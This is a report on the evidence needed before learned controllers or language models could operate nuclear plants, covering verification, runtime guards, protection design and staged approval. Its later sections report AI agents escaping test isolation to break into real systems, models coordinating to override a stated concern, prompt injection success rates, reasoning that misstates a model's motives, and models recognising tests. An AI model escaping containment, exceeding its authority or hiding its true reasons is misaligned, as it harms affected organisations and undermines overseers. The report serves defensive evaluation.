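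*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that the original checks took from seconds to days and that some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs completed all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 checks and found a counterexample in the other 47.

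The table gives a selection of results for the overall winner, a program called α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Weights | Inputs | Proven | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power-grid predictions | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
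| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier, medium | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifier, large | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The feedwater network from the first section, with 4,929 weights and 128 units, is about the size of the sentence classifiers. The competition allowed only 20 seconds for each check of those classifiers, so size alone shouldn't prevent anyone from verifying a feedwater policy.

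The 18 properties for the largest network in the table concern small changes to the pixels of particular images, so each proof covers only a tiny region around one image. A proof for a plant would have to cover the whole operating envelope. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, were hard to verify even with fewer than 80,000 weights.

The verification programs make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 entries gave at least one answer that Ladner and colleagues counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. One entry had 955 such answers, many of them due to a last-minute bug, and even α,β-CROWN had one. The program in second place had none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool. A nuclear regulator might reasonably be nervous about relying on a program written that way. The best solution would be for the program to output its proof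 in a form that a much simpler program can check, so that it would hardly matter who or what wrote the verification program. The competition's organisers name this as a long-term goal.

Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but the plant's computer rounds its results. A developer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, such as 74 percent when the plant's limit is 75.

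### Following the controller and the plant together

Checking the network alone doesn't show that the plant will stay safe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reached the conclusion in its title by analysing the networks and the aircraft's motion together. The safety of airline passengers or a plant's neighbours depends on that combined behaviour, which a list of the network's properties may not establish.

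Closed-loop reachability analysis determines which states the plant and controller can reach together. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes forward analysis, which follows the possible initial states through time, and backward analysis, which starts with a target, such as a collision, and looks for the states that lead to it.

Forward analysis alternates between the controller and the plant, as in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026). It first bounds the commands the controller could give in any state the plant might currently be in. It then holds each command constant until the next control step and calculates every state the plant model could reach.

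Suppose a water level starts within 4 centimetres of its target, the policy corrects half of the error at each step, and an outside disturbance d moves the level by up to 1 centimetre. The next error is

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − 0.5xₖ + dₖ

The largest possible error falls from 4 centimetres to 3, then 2.5, and approaches 2, so the level never moves more than 4 centimetres from its target. A cruder program that bounded the level and the correction separately would allow an error of 4, a correction of 2 in the wrong direction and a disturbance of 1. It would report a possible error of 7 centimetres after one step and 11.5 after two, although neither can happen. Early methods for learned policies often had this kind of problem, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

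Newer methods are better, but the systems they handle are still small. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tested a program called CLIPPER on 12 standard problems. Among the largest were an aircraft model with 12 variables and an attitude-control problem with six. CLIPPER solved both, while CORA, an established program, was inconclusive on both. A simplified model of one steam generator might have a similar number of variables, but a safety code's model of a whole plant can have thousands. A closed-loop proof therefore looks feasible for a feedwater controller, but not for an AI that handles every kind of emergency.

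Any such proof applies to the real plant only if the plant stays within the model's assumptions. If a failing pump made the disturbance in the example as large as 3 centimetres, the error could grow from 4 centimetres to 5, then 5.5, and approach 6, even though the proof would still be correct for the model. The 4-centimetre bound holds for any disturbance of up to 2 centimetres. The developer could use the spare margin to cover errors in the model, and show from plant data that model errors and disturbances together stay below 2 centimetres per step. Engineers can measure this, so it is more useful than a general statement that the simulator is accurate.

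One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerned the stability of a controller for a four-rotor drone. To simplify the task, the problems' designers replaced the drone's physics with a small neural network trained to imitate it. Two programs completed all 80 checks, but their proofs apply to a real drone only if someone has bounded the difference between the network and the physics.

The property being proved can also be the wrong one. A policy that always kept the feedwater valve shut would satisfy "never open beyond 75 percent", but the steam generator would boil dry.

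### A guard that switches in time

A runtime guard doesn't require a proof about the learned policy at all. The usual design is called the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler fallback controller that engineers can verify, and a module that decides between them. For feedwater, it could work like this:

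1. The learned policy proposes a valve position.
2. A monitor with its own sensors calculates the worst state the plant could reach before the next check if the valve moves there.
3. If the fallback could still recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the fallback, perhaps the two-term rule from the first section, takes control of the valve.
5. The policy gets control back only after the plant has been well inside its limits for some time, so that the two controllers don't keep swapping.

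The monitor has to switch before the plant reaches its limit. Suppose the protection system trips the reactor when the steam generator level falls to 20 percent. The policy's worst command could make the level fall by 0.5 percentage points a second. The monitor checks every 2 seconds, and the fallback needs 20 seconds to restore the flow. The level falls at about half speed on average while the flow recovers. If v is the rate of fall, T the time between checks, τ the recovery time and ε the sensor error, the switching level must be at least

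L = 20 + v·(T + τ/2) + ε

With a sensor error of 2 points, L is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28 percent. A guard that switched at 21 percent would act before the limit but still fail to prevent a trip. If valve wear made recovery take 40 seconds, the right switching level would be 33 percent.

The region from which the fallback is certain to recover therefore determines how much freedom the AI gets. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, make this point about Simplex designs in general. If engineers can certify only a small region, the guard will often interrupt the AI when it was doing nothing wrong. They use several fallbacks and calculate the recovery region for current conditions. In tests with deliberate faults, this method kept the system safe, including when the main controller had learned by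 imitation.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such guards where complete verification isn't feasible. But a guard needs a simple fallback that is safe in every state in which the monitor might hand over control. The feedwater valve has such a fallback, but most of the crew's emergency work doesn't, because the reactor still produces decay heat after it is shut down, and the right way to remove that heat depends on what has failed.

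### The GURU microreactor proposal

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) propose a more elaborate guard for a microreactor of about 100 kilowatts. GURU is a general automation system from their company, MSBAI, and the reactor is one of several uses. A learned layer would suggest how to turn the control drums. A second layer would compare the suggestion and its predicted result with live measurements, and reject the suggestion if the prediction error was too large. A simplified physics model would then run about 100 variations of the movement. If the movement broke a hard limit, such as the maximum fuel temperature, the system would discard it, apply a conventional protective action and alert a human supervisor.

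The best feature is that a high score from the learned layer can't outweigh a broken limit. Simulations of aircraft teams in another GURU application show why this matters. The controller treated keeping aircraft apart as only one of several objectives. After a later round of training, the share of successful runs rose from 56 to 70 percent, but the share with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent.

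For the reactor, Grosvenor and colleagues have demonstrated only some of the pieces, all on computers. They have a controller that works on a much-simplified reactor model, a prototype that detects disturbances added to reactor data, and a physics code that agrees with published benchmarks. In one benchmark, the code matched the measured multiplication factor (the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one) to within 0.0006. But the benchmarks mostly concern steady conditions, and the guard would have to predict rapid changes. The part that would reject a dangerous command is still a "research target", and they do not claim to have operated a reactor.

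Two aspects of the design need more work. If 3 percent of the possible conditions would break a limit, 100 randomly chosen variations would miss all of them about 5 percent of the time, so the developers would have to choose the variations deliberately or prove a bound on the worst one. They also describe the physics check as independent of the learned layer, but they plan to use the same detailed physics simulations to train that layer and to set the check's limits. An error in those simulations could cause errors in both.

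### What independent protection is worth

Suppose the learned policy issues a dangerous command ten times a year, and its guard misses one in 100 of them. The protection system then faces f = 0.1 dangerous demands a year from the AI. If the protection fails on one demand in 10,000, so that p = 0.0001, the combined accident rate is

f·p = 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.00001 a year

This equals the allowance of one accident in 100,000 reactor-years from the earlier section on reliability. The table lists how much evidence would be needed to show that the AI meets this allowance with different levels of protection.

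| Chance that protection fails on a demand | Dangerous demands the AI may cause | Reactor-years without one, for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 in 100,000 years | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 years | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 years | 30 |

Thirty reactor-years is a realistic amount of experience, since 30 plants running the same policy could collect it in a year. But the AI would have to do better than the target to have a good chance of passing. An AI that caused exactly 0.1 dangerous demands per reactor-year would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 30 reactor-years without one. At a rate of 0.01, the chance would be 74 percent. If one demand occurred, the experience required would rise to about 47 reactor-years.

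The lower target also makes simulator evidence more useful. If the plant has ten disturbances a year, the target allows the AI to mishandle one in 100 of them. A few hundred simulated disturbances without a failure could support the claim that the AI meets this target, provided the simulation gap is well below 1 in 100.

### When the multiplication fails

Multiplying f by p assumes that whatever leads the AI into trouble has no effect on the protection. If the same cause also disables the protection in a share c of the AI's dangerous demands, the accident rate is roughly

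f·(p + c)

With c at 1 percent, the rate is 0.1 × 0.0101, or about 0.001 a year, which is 100 times worse. An owner would have to argue from the design that c is small enough, because showing by counting failures that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 dangerous demands, or 300,000 reactor-years at 0.1 demands a year.

The AI controller and the protection system can fail together if they share a sensor. If a level sensor reads too high, the AI cuts the feedwater, and a trip that relies on the same sensor won't detect that the level is falling. IEEE 603 already requires that if one failure both causes the problem and disables a protection channel, the remaining channels must still be able to respond, even with another failure among them. An AI that reads many sensors has more of these connections between control and protection for a reviewer to examine.

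Shared software is the other main concern. It is the dominant one in digital control equipment, according to a 2026 study by Liu and Ma at Idaho National Laboratory, cited by Grosvenor and colleagues. The usual defence is diversity, which means doing the same safety job with a different design. For example, NRC rules require pressurised water reactors to have equipment that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the control rods fail to drop, and this equipment must differ in design from the reactor trip system.

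The NRC also has a 1993 policy, expanded in 2023, on common-cause failure in digital safety systems. Applicants must look for shared faults that could disable a safety function and analyse the consequences of such a failure during each design-basis accident. If the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant needs a different way to perform that function. The control room must also have independent displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions. The 2023 version gives applicants more room to justify other solutions with risk analysis.

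The policy covers safety systems, so it wouldn't automatically apply to an AI in the ordinary controls, but it gives a regulator a good model for the interface between the two. The simplest protection to pair with a learned controller is a conventional system with separate sensors and no learned parts, preferably hard-wired like the backup at Sizewell B. A relay that compares pressure with a fixed number is unlikely to share a training error with a neural network. Both could still be built on the same mistaken assumption about the plant, such as that a high pressurizer level means plenty of water. The policy also relies on manual controls, which need someone there to use them, and the AI may have replaced the crew.

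The AI may also create conditions the protection wasn't designed for. Engineers choose trip limits by analysing accidents that begin from a range of expected conditions. An AI could leave the control rods in an unusual pattern that concentrates the power in one part of the core. A trip based on total power might then come too late to stop the fuel there from overheating. Training could also encourage the AI to run close to a trip limit, leaving less margin for the next disturbance. The owner can limit the rods' positions and speeds with equipment the AI can't change. An independent team should also search for the worst sequence of commands within those limits and repeat the accident analysis from the resulting conditions. If the protection can handle that sequence, the AI's reasons for any particular command matter much less.

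The AI might also disable the equipment or use up the supplies that the protection system depends on. It could stop the injection pumps, as the Three Mile Island crew nearly did, drain the tank that supplies emergency feedwater, or wear out a relief valve by opening it repeatedly. Wiring the AI and the protection computer separately wouldn't prevent this if both can command the same pump. The protection system's commands must take priority, and the AI must have no way to reset or bypass them. The plant should also reserve enough water and battery power for the protection system, in supplies the AI can't draw on.

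Even when the protection works, a trip carries some risk. The plant then depends on the equipment that removes decay heat, and thick metal parts go through another cycle of cooling and heating. The sudden loss of a large generator can also disturb the grid that powers the plant's pumps. If one trip in 100,000 led to core damage, a single extra trip each year would use up the AI's whole allowance of 0.00001. The NRC already counts unplanned shutdowns and gives extra attention to any plant with more than three in 7,000 hours of operation. A regulator could set a lower threshold for trips caused by the AI and withdraw the AI's authority if it exceeded that threshold.

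These replies are good enough for a controller with narrow authority, because engineers can list everything it can command and check the worst case. They become weaker as the AI gains control of more systems, because the number of possible combinations of commands grows quickly and the AI can affect more of the protection system's own equipment.

### Which functions an AI could take

| Function | What limits a bad decision | Evidence needed |
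|---|---|---|
| Adjusting feedwater, pressure or power within a fixed range | Equipment limits, a runtime guard and separate protection | Modest: about 30 reactor-years or equivalent tests, plus a worst-command analysis |
| Requesting an early trip, with no power to prevent one | The conventional trip still works | Modest, mainly on how often it trips unnecessarily |
| Controlling rods, feedwater and pressure together | Separate protection, if it can handle the combinations | A new accident analysis, then much longer tests |
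| Choosing how to cool the core after a shutdown | The crew, if it has time to check | At least the 1 in 10,000 claim from the section on reliability, if nothing else can correct a mistake |
| Stopping safety pumps, or changing or bypassing protection | Possibly nothing | No convincing method exists for a large reactor |

The AI can do the first of these jobs without a proof about its network, because the safety case depends on the guard and the protection. A proof would still be useful for a small network, because attempting it could reveal dangerous commands before installation and reduce the number of trips. For a reactor that stays within the NRC's proposed dose limit whatever its controller does, the first three jobs might need only modest evidence.

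On a large reactor, the boundary falls roughly where the AI's decisions start to determine whether the protection works. An AI with a few known weaknesses could adjust the feedwater for years and cause nothing worse than an occasional shutdown. If it had authority over the injection pumps, one of those weaknesses could uncover the core.

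## What extra evidence would a general-purpose model need?

A language model working as an operator would read procedures, maintenance notes and messages as well as instruments, so engineers couldn't list its possible inputs and actions as they can for a narrow learned policy. Developers have begun to connect such models to real equipment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has opened a preview of a shared specification for AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) that operate laboratory and factory instruments. Evidence on running a whole plant still comes mostly from simulators.

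### Language models in simulated plants

The most informative experiment so far is *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), in which four language models had to handle faults in a simulated acetone plant. The plant has a reactor, a distillation column, eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. When a statistical monitor confirms a fault, the model receives the alarms, the trends and a list of likely causes, and proposes up to three commands. It can change a setpoint or the feed rate, start a spare pump, operate some auxiliary equipment, or do nothing, but it can't change a protection limit or bypass a safety function.

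| Who responds to the fault | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with checks on their proposals | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with no checks | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with a second call to the same model as reviewer | 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with fixed rules as reviewer | 7 |

In four of the scenarios the condenser lost its cooling, and none of the single commands that Vyas and Mercangöz tried could save the run, so five stops is close to the best result we could expect. The fixed rules check that the model has cited real measurements, has authority for the command and has followed the procedure. They helped the weakest model a lot, while a second opinion from the same model didn't help.

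Some of the checks also simulated each proposal before allowing it, using an exact copy of the simulated plant in its current state. No owner of a real plant has such a copy. With only 20 scenarios, even a perfect record would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 14 percent.

The nuclear experiments cover less. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o advised on a routine start-up and recommended steps of 5 percent with 30-second pauses, which is sensible for a planned task. *NuHF Claw* (2026) uses a simulator of HTR-PM, a Chinese high-temperature reactor, and converts written procedures into fixed paths through the control screens to keep the language model from deviating from the procedures.

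*TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) used language models to imitate the human crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Only 10 of 23 usable runs for Three Mile Island, and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl, matched the historical record on all five measures of teamwork. Another eight runs were unusable because a model wrote its report in a format the software couldn't read. The scores measure how well the models imitated the crews, not how safely they would run a plant. But runs of the same accident can turn out quite differently, and a badly formatted command would be a serious error in a control room.

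### Same plant, different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks among the likely ones at random. Developers can make it always pick the most likely one, as Vyas and Mercangöz did with the models they ran themselves. The output of models that run on an outside company's computers may still vary a little.

An examiner can measure this variation by repeating one scenario many times from the same starting state. The zero-failure formula still holds when the model's behavior is random, since 46,050 different scenarios run once each still give a fair estimate of the average failure rate. But randomness makes corrections harder to check. If a model mishandles a scenario in 5 percent of attempts, it will probably pass a single retest even if the developer has changed nothing. The examiner would need 59 passes in a row to show, at 95 percent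 confidence, that the failure rate in that scenario is below 5 percent, and those passes would not show how often the model fails in any other scenario.

Even with the randomness removed, a model's commands can still depend on how its input is worded. An examiner could test for this by keeping the plant's state fixed and rewording a procedure, reordering the alarms or converting the units, none of which should change the command. The examiner should also make small edits that should change the command, such as replacing "open" with "closed", because a model that ignored the text would pass the rewording test. Passing both tests would show that the model follows the meaning of the kinds of text the examiner tried.

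No test can cover all possible text. A feedwater policy receives measurements with known ranges, but nobody knows how to define similar ranges for written messages. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ strings of 100 words, and changing one word can reverse the meaning.

The range of actions is easier to examine. An examiner could connect the model to a simulated plant that accepts every command, including ones no operator should give, then give the model unfamiliar and irrelevant documents and record which commands it sends. If it never sends one outside its job, that's a good sign about how it usually behaves. The owner should still restrict which commands the model can send, because the restriction also works for documents that nobody tested.

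### Instructions from the wrong source

A language model receives both its instructions and its information as text. An attacker could therefore hide an instruction in a document or message, and the model might follow it. *NRT-Bench* measured this with teams of five AI operators in a simulated nuclear control room. Attackers sent the team false messages, and an attack counted as successful if the simulated plant lost a critical safety function.

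When the researchers replayed the same 149 attack sessions against four models, between 8.7 and 12.1 percent succeeded. When the attacking program wrote new messages for each model and adapted them to the model's responses, it succeeded in 23.7 percent of sessions against one model and 37.5 percent against another. The two sets of sessions weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. A set of ten software safeguards reduced the rate from 27.1 to 20.2 percent for one model but made no clear difference for the other. A regulator therefore couldn't approve the safeguards once and assume they would work with a different model.

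Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. *NRT-Bench* takes this as a sign that a panel of different models could catch one another's mistakes. But random failures at each model's average rate would be expected to produce a similar result, with about 55 sessions defeating at least one model and almost none defeating all four. The researchers ran each model only once per session, so the models might fail in different sessions on a rerun. Repeated runs would show whether the models have different weaknesses.

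A regulator could require a similar test, with independent attackers, the applicant's exact software and a better plant model. A pass would show only that those attackers failed in the time they had. It wouldn't give a failure probability, because the formula assumes that demands arrive at random, but an attacker chooses the messages most likely to work.

### When agents under test reached real systems

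In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found flaws in a shared service and used it to exchange messages and get online. Many were looking for answers to the test.

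One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

People also missed warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

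Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that three models had gained access to real organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in transcripts that its first search had missed.

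Both companies changed how they run tests:

- OpenAI is building more isolated test environments and now requires automated monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust unauthorised instructions.
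- Anthropic added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they take effect, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It asks outside testers to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of as claims that may turn out to be false ("you have no internet access").

These were tests of hacking, with many of the usual safeguards off, and operating a plant doesn't involve attacking systems. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. That is encouraging, but it also means that a test result applies only to the set-up tested. A regulator would have to test the model with the exact instructions, tools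 and monitors that the plant will use.

To test whether the model stays within its authorised scope, an examiner could give it access to the controls of a second simulated reactor and instruct it not to use them. The examiner would then make the permitted task difficult and record any attempt to use the forbidden controls. A pass would show that the model obeys that instruction when the task is that difficult.

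The pressure matters because impossible tasks contributed to the OpenAI incident. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic now wants testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable. An AI operator's examination still needs unwinnable scenarios, so the examiner should run them on computers with no connection to a real plant and give the model an acceptable way out, such as handing control to the crew.

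### Reasons that don't explain the action

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which would be very useful to an inspector if it were reliable. Anthropic first reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. The company has since concluded that what the models wrote didn't justify such strong claims.

Anthropic checked the explanation by rerunning the models from points partway through the incidents with edited evidence. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the edited evidence pointed more clearly to the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its stated belief therefore doesn't seem to have driven its actions. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads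 a model's reasoning, would have missed this incident because it classified the activity as unreal based on that reasoning. A runtime guard for a plant should therefore judge the command and the plant's condition, and ignore the model's explanation.

The same method would work in a plant simulator. Suppose a model stops the injection pumps and writes that it did so because the water is well below boiling. The examiner could go back to the moment before, change only the measurements of the margin to boiling so that they show water close to boiling, and run the model again 50 times. If it still stops the pumps, its explanation was wrong and its decision is dangerous. If it leaves them running, the margin influences the decision in that situation, though something the model didn't mention may influence it too.

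### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, measured how often a model's reasoning mentioned being tested. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run.

Models can also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. It scored above 0.7 on all six, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often wrote about being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues,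 2026) offers a tool that measures how reliably a model recognises tests and how recognisable a particular test is.

It's less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites Sheshadri and colleagues, who found a gap of more than 1 percent between the two settings in only five of 25 models. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that awareness a model puts into words has limited effect. These results are reassuring for a chatbot, but if an operator may fail only once in 10,000 emergencies, a gap of 1 percent would be 100 times the allowed failure rate.

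The reliability formula assumes that test runs represent use. In the worst case, a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of n tests, then only

(1 − a)·n

of them provide evidence about its behaviour in use. With a at 20.6 percent, 46,050 passes are worth about 36,600, and the claim weakens slightly, from 1 in 10,000 to 1.3 in 10,000. With a at 99 percent, they are worth about 460 and support a claim of only 1 in 100. An examiner can't learn a from the model's written reasoning alone.

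A model can also make the opposite error of taking a real situation for a test, which may make it less careful. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation and found that two newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after writing that their environment was simulated. A model at a nuclear plant could mistake a real accident for a drill, because several pieces of equipment failing at once looks much more like a test than a normal shift.

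A highly realistic simulator removes some clues that the model is being tested, such as sensors with no electrical noise, but the emergency itself is also a clue because real ones are rare. If a plant loses its feedwater once in ten years, an examiner would have to simulate ten years of operation for each test to present that event at its natural frequency.

The examiner can at least measure the problem, using two checks. The first is to mix records from the simulator and the real plant and see whether the model, or a classifier that reads its internal activity, can tell them apart. If neither does better than guessing, the simulator is convincing for ordinary operation, but there are very few records of real accidents for the same comparison. The second is to run the same emergency with two labels, "drill" and "live plant", and compare the commands. Identical commands would show that the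 label makes no difference, although the model might still have inferred from something other than the label whether the emergency was real.

### The case for a broad model

A supporter of general-purpose models could reply that the worst accidents are often the ones no designer foresaw. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that process plants still rely heavily on operators when a fault falls outside the written logic. They propose using a language model as a planner, with a separate program to check every proposal. Checking takes time, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) asks whether agents can find a good response quickly enough.

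Three Mile Island lends this argument some support, because a policy trained only on the operators' simulator couldn't have learned why the pressurizer level was rising. A general-purpose model would have learned the physics of boiling from many other sources, but it might lack information about the plant. Hwang and colleagues note that much of the documentation on reactor operation is proprietary or hard to find, so we shouldn't assume that the model will do well without further training.

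None of these experiments tests whether broad knowledge helps with unforeseen faults. A fair comparison would put a general-purpose model, a model trained only on plant data (as Lee and colleagues' was) and a good conventional system through the same new scenarios. An independent team would write the scenarios after all three designs were final, leaving out famous accidents that may be in the general-purpose model's training data. Each system would get the same measurements, commands and time. If the conventional system saved the plant in 50 percent of the scenarios and the general-purpose model in 65 percent, the examiner would need to run each system through about 170 scenarios to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Licensed crews should also attempt a sample of the scenarios. The examiner should count the runs in which each system made things worse, and the tests should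 include some ordinary faults that the conventional system already handles.

Like a narrow policy, a general-purpose model would need less evidence if it had less authority. If it can only start a spare pump or move a setpoint within a fixed range, and engineers have checked the worst combination of those commands, odd wording or a false message could cause a shutdown but probably not an accident. Advice also needs less evidence if the operator can check it in time. For example, an operator following start-up advice in 5 percent steps can check the temperatures after each step.

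However, limiting a general-purpose model to a short list of commands removes much of the reason for using one. Its broad knowledge would be most valuable in an accident where the right action is one that nobody had listed in advance. A model that only advised the crew could still suggest that action, and they could carry it out if they had time to check it.

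## How could control be handed over in stages, and approval kept valid?

The owner of a new reactor raises its power in steps and stops at each step to check the results. An AI controller could gain authority in a similar way, starting with shadow operation on live plant data. But any approval would apply to one version of the AI at one plant, and both will change over the years.

### How a new reactor reaches full power

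The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides a new plant's tests into phases. The preoperational tests come before the reactor has fuel and usually last at least nine months. The staff then load the fuel, start the first chain reaction and test the plant at low power, normally below 5 percent. After that they raise the power, with hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 percent, where designated people must approve the results before the staff raise it again.

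At Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, this last phase included more than 40 tests, with pauses at 30, 50 and 75 percent power, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. In the final test, the unit suddenly lost 50 percent of its electrical load while running at full power. It responded as designed, as it had during an earlier transformer fire that stopped the programme for about a month.

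The NRC also wants owners to schedule the tests so that plant safety never depends entirely on untested equipment. For an AI, this would mean testing the runtime guard, the fallback controller and the protection system on the plant before the AI sends its first command. Engineers must also predict the plant's response to each test, using the values they expect rather than the pessimistic ones from the accident analysis. These predictions resemble the registered predictions that an AI's developer could file.

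An AI's early mistakes would do less harm in a new reactor than in a working plant, because new fuel contains few fission products and so gives off little decay heat. A plant that has run for a year still has a lot of decay heat to remove if something goes wrong, even when the staff have lowered the power to 25 percent for a test. For an AI fitted to a working plant, the restart after refuelling is a better time to begin, because the old fuel has had weeks to cool.

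### From shadow operation to an unattended plant

The table sets out one possible programme, in which feedwater is the first loop under AI control. Some of the numbers come from the earlier calculations.

| Stage | Evidence gathered | Condition for entering | Finding that stops progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shadow operation:** staff record the AI's commands | Differences from the crew's commands; accuracy of the AI's forecasts | Simulator tests passed; data can flow only from the plant to the AI | A command that would have broken a limit |
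| **Advice:** the crew decides | Whether the crew rejects bad advice, tested in a simulator | About 300 disturbances in shadow operation with no dangerous command | The crew accepts bad advice or has no time to check it |
| **One loop:** the AI controls feedwater while the crew watches | Response to disturbances; every action by the guard | Guard and fallback tested on the plant; worst commands analysed | A reactor trip caused by the AI, or a bad command that the guard missed |
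| **Wider supervised control:** feedwater, rods and pressure together | Effects of one loop on another | About 30 reactor-years without a dangerous demand; a new accident analysis | An interaction that the simulator didn't predict |
| **Unattended operation** within an envelope | Whether the AI recognises the envelope's edge; how fast people respond to a call | The plant stays safe if nobody responds promptly | The AI leaves the envelope without handing over |

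The 300 disturbances would have to come from many plants. A plant with ten disturbances a year has about 15 in an 18-month fuel cycle. If the AI proposed nothing dangerous in any of them, its rate of dangerous commands could still be as high as 18 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Thirty such plants would have 300 disturbances in a year, and if the AI proposed nothing dangerous in any of those, the upper limit would fall to 1 percent.

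Before shadow operation starts, the owner should write down what counts as a dangerous command. Otherwise people will be tempted to explain away each dangerous command afterwards. The crew isn't always right when it disagrees with the AI, so it would help if the reviewers didn't know whether a command came from the AI or the crew.

A serious limitation of shadow operation is that the AI's commands never affect the plant. Suppose a steam generator receives 500 kilograms of feedwater a second, and the AI's command is always 1 percent too high. In shadow operation this looks like a tiny disagreement, because the existing controller keeps the water level steady. With the AI in control, the extra water would add up to 18 tonnes in an hour unless the AI detected the rising level and reduced the flow. Only the one-loop stage can show whether the AI makes that correction on the real plant.

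That stage also tests the switch back to the fallback. Recall that the conventional rule adds a term for the present error to a term that accumulates past errors. If the second term keeps accumulating while the AI is in charge, it can end up far from the right value. Suppose the AI is holding the valve at 60 percent open, the present error contributes 6 points, and the accumulated term has drifted to 80. At the switch, the valve would jump to 86 percent. The fallback should instead reset its accumulated term to

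60 − 6 = 54

so that the valve starts from where the AI left it. Engineers have done this with conventional controllers for decades, but someone still has to test it at every hold point.

A plant doesn't need to complete every stage. An owner might reasonably stop permanently at one-loop control, because the later stages require far more evidence and the feedwater controller may already provide much of the benefit.

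### Which faults can staff cause on purpose?

The start-up programme for a new pressurised water reactor includes some fairly violent tests.

| Fault | Approximate power |
|---|---|
| The turbine generator and all outside electricity fail together | 10–20% |
| One control rod is fully inserted out of line with the others | 50% |
| A feedwater heater fails | 50% and 90% |
| Reactor coolant pumps trip | 100% |
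| The turbine trips | 100% |
| The generator suddenly loses its whole load | 100% |

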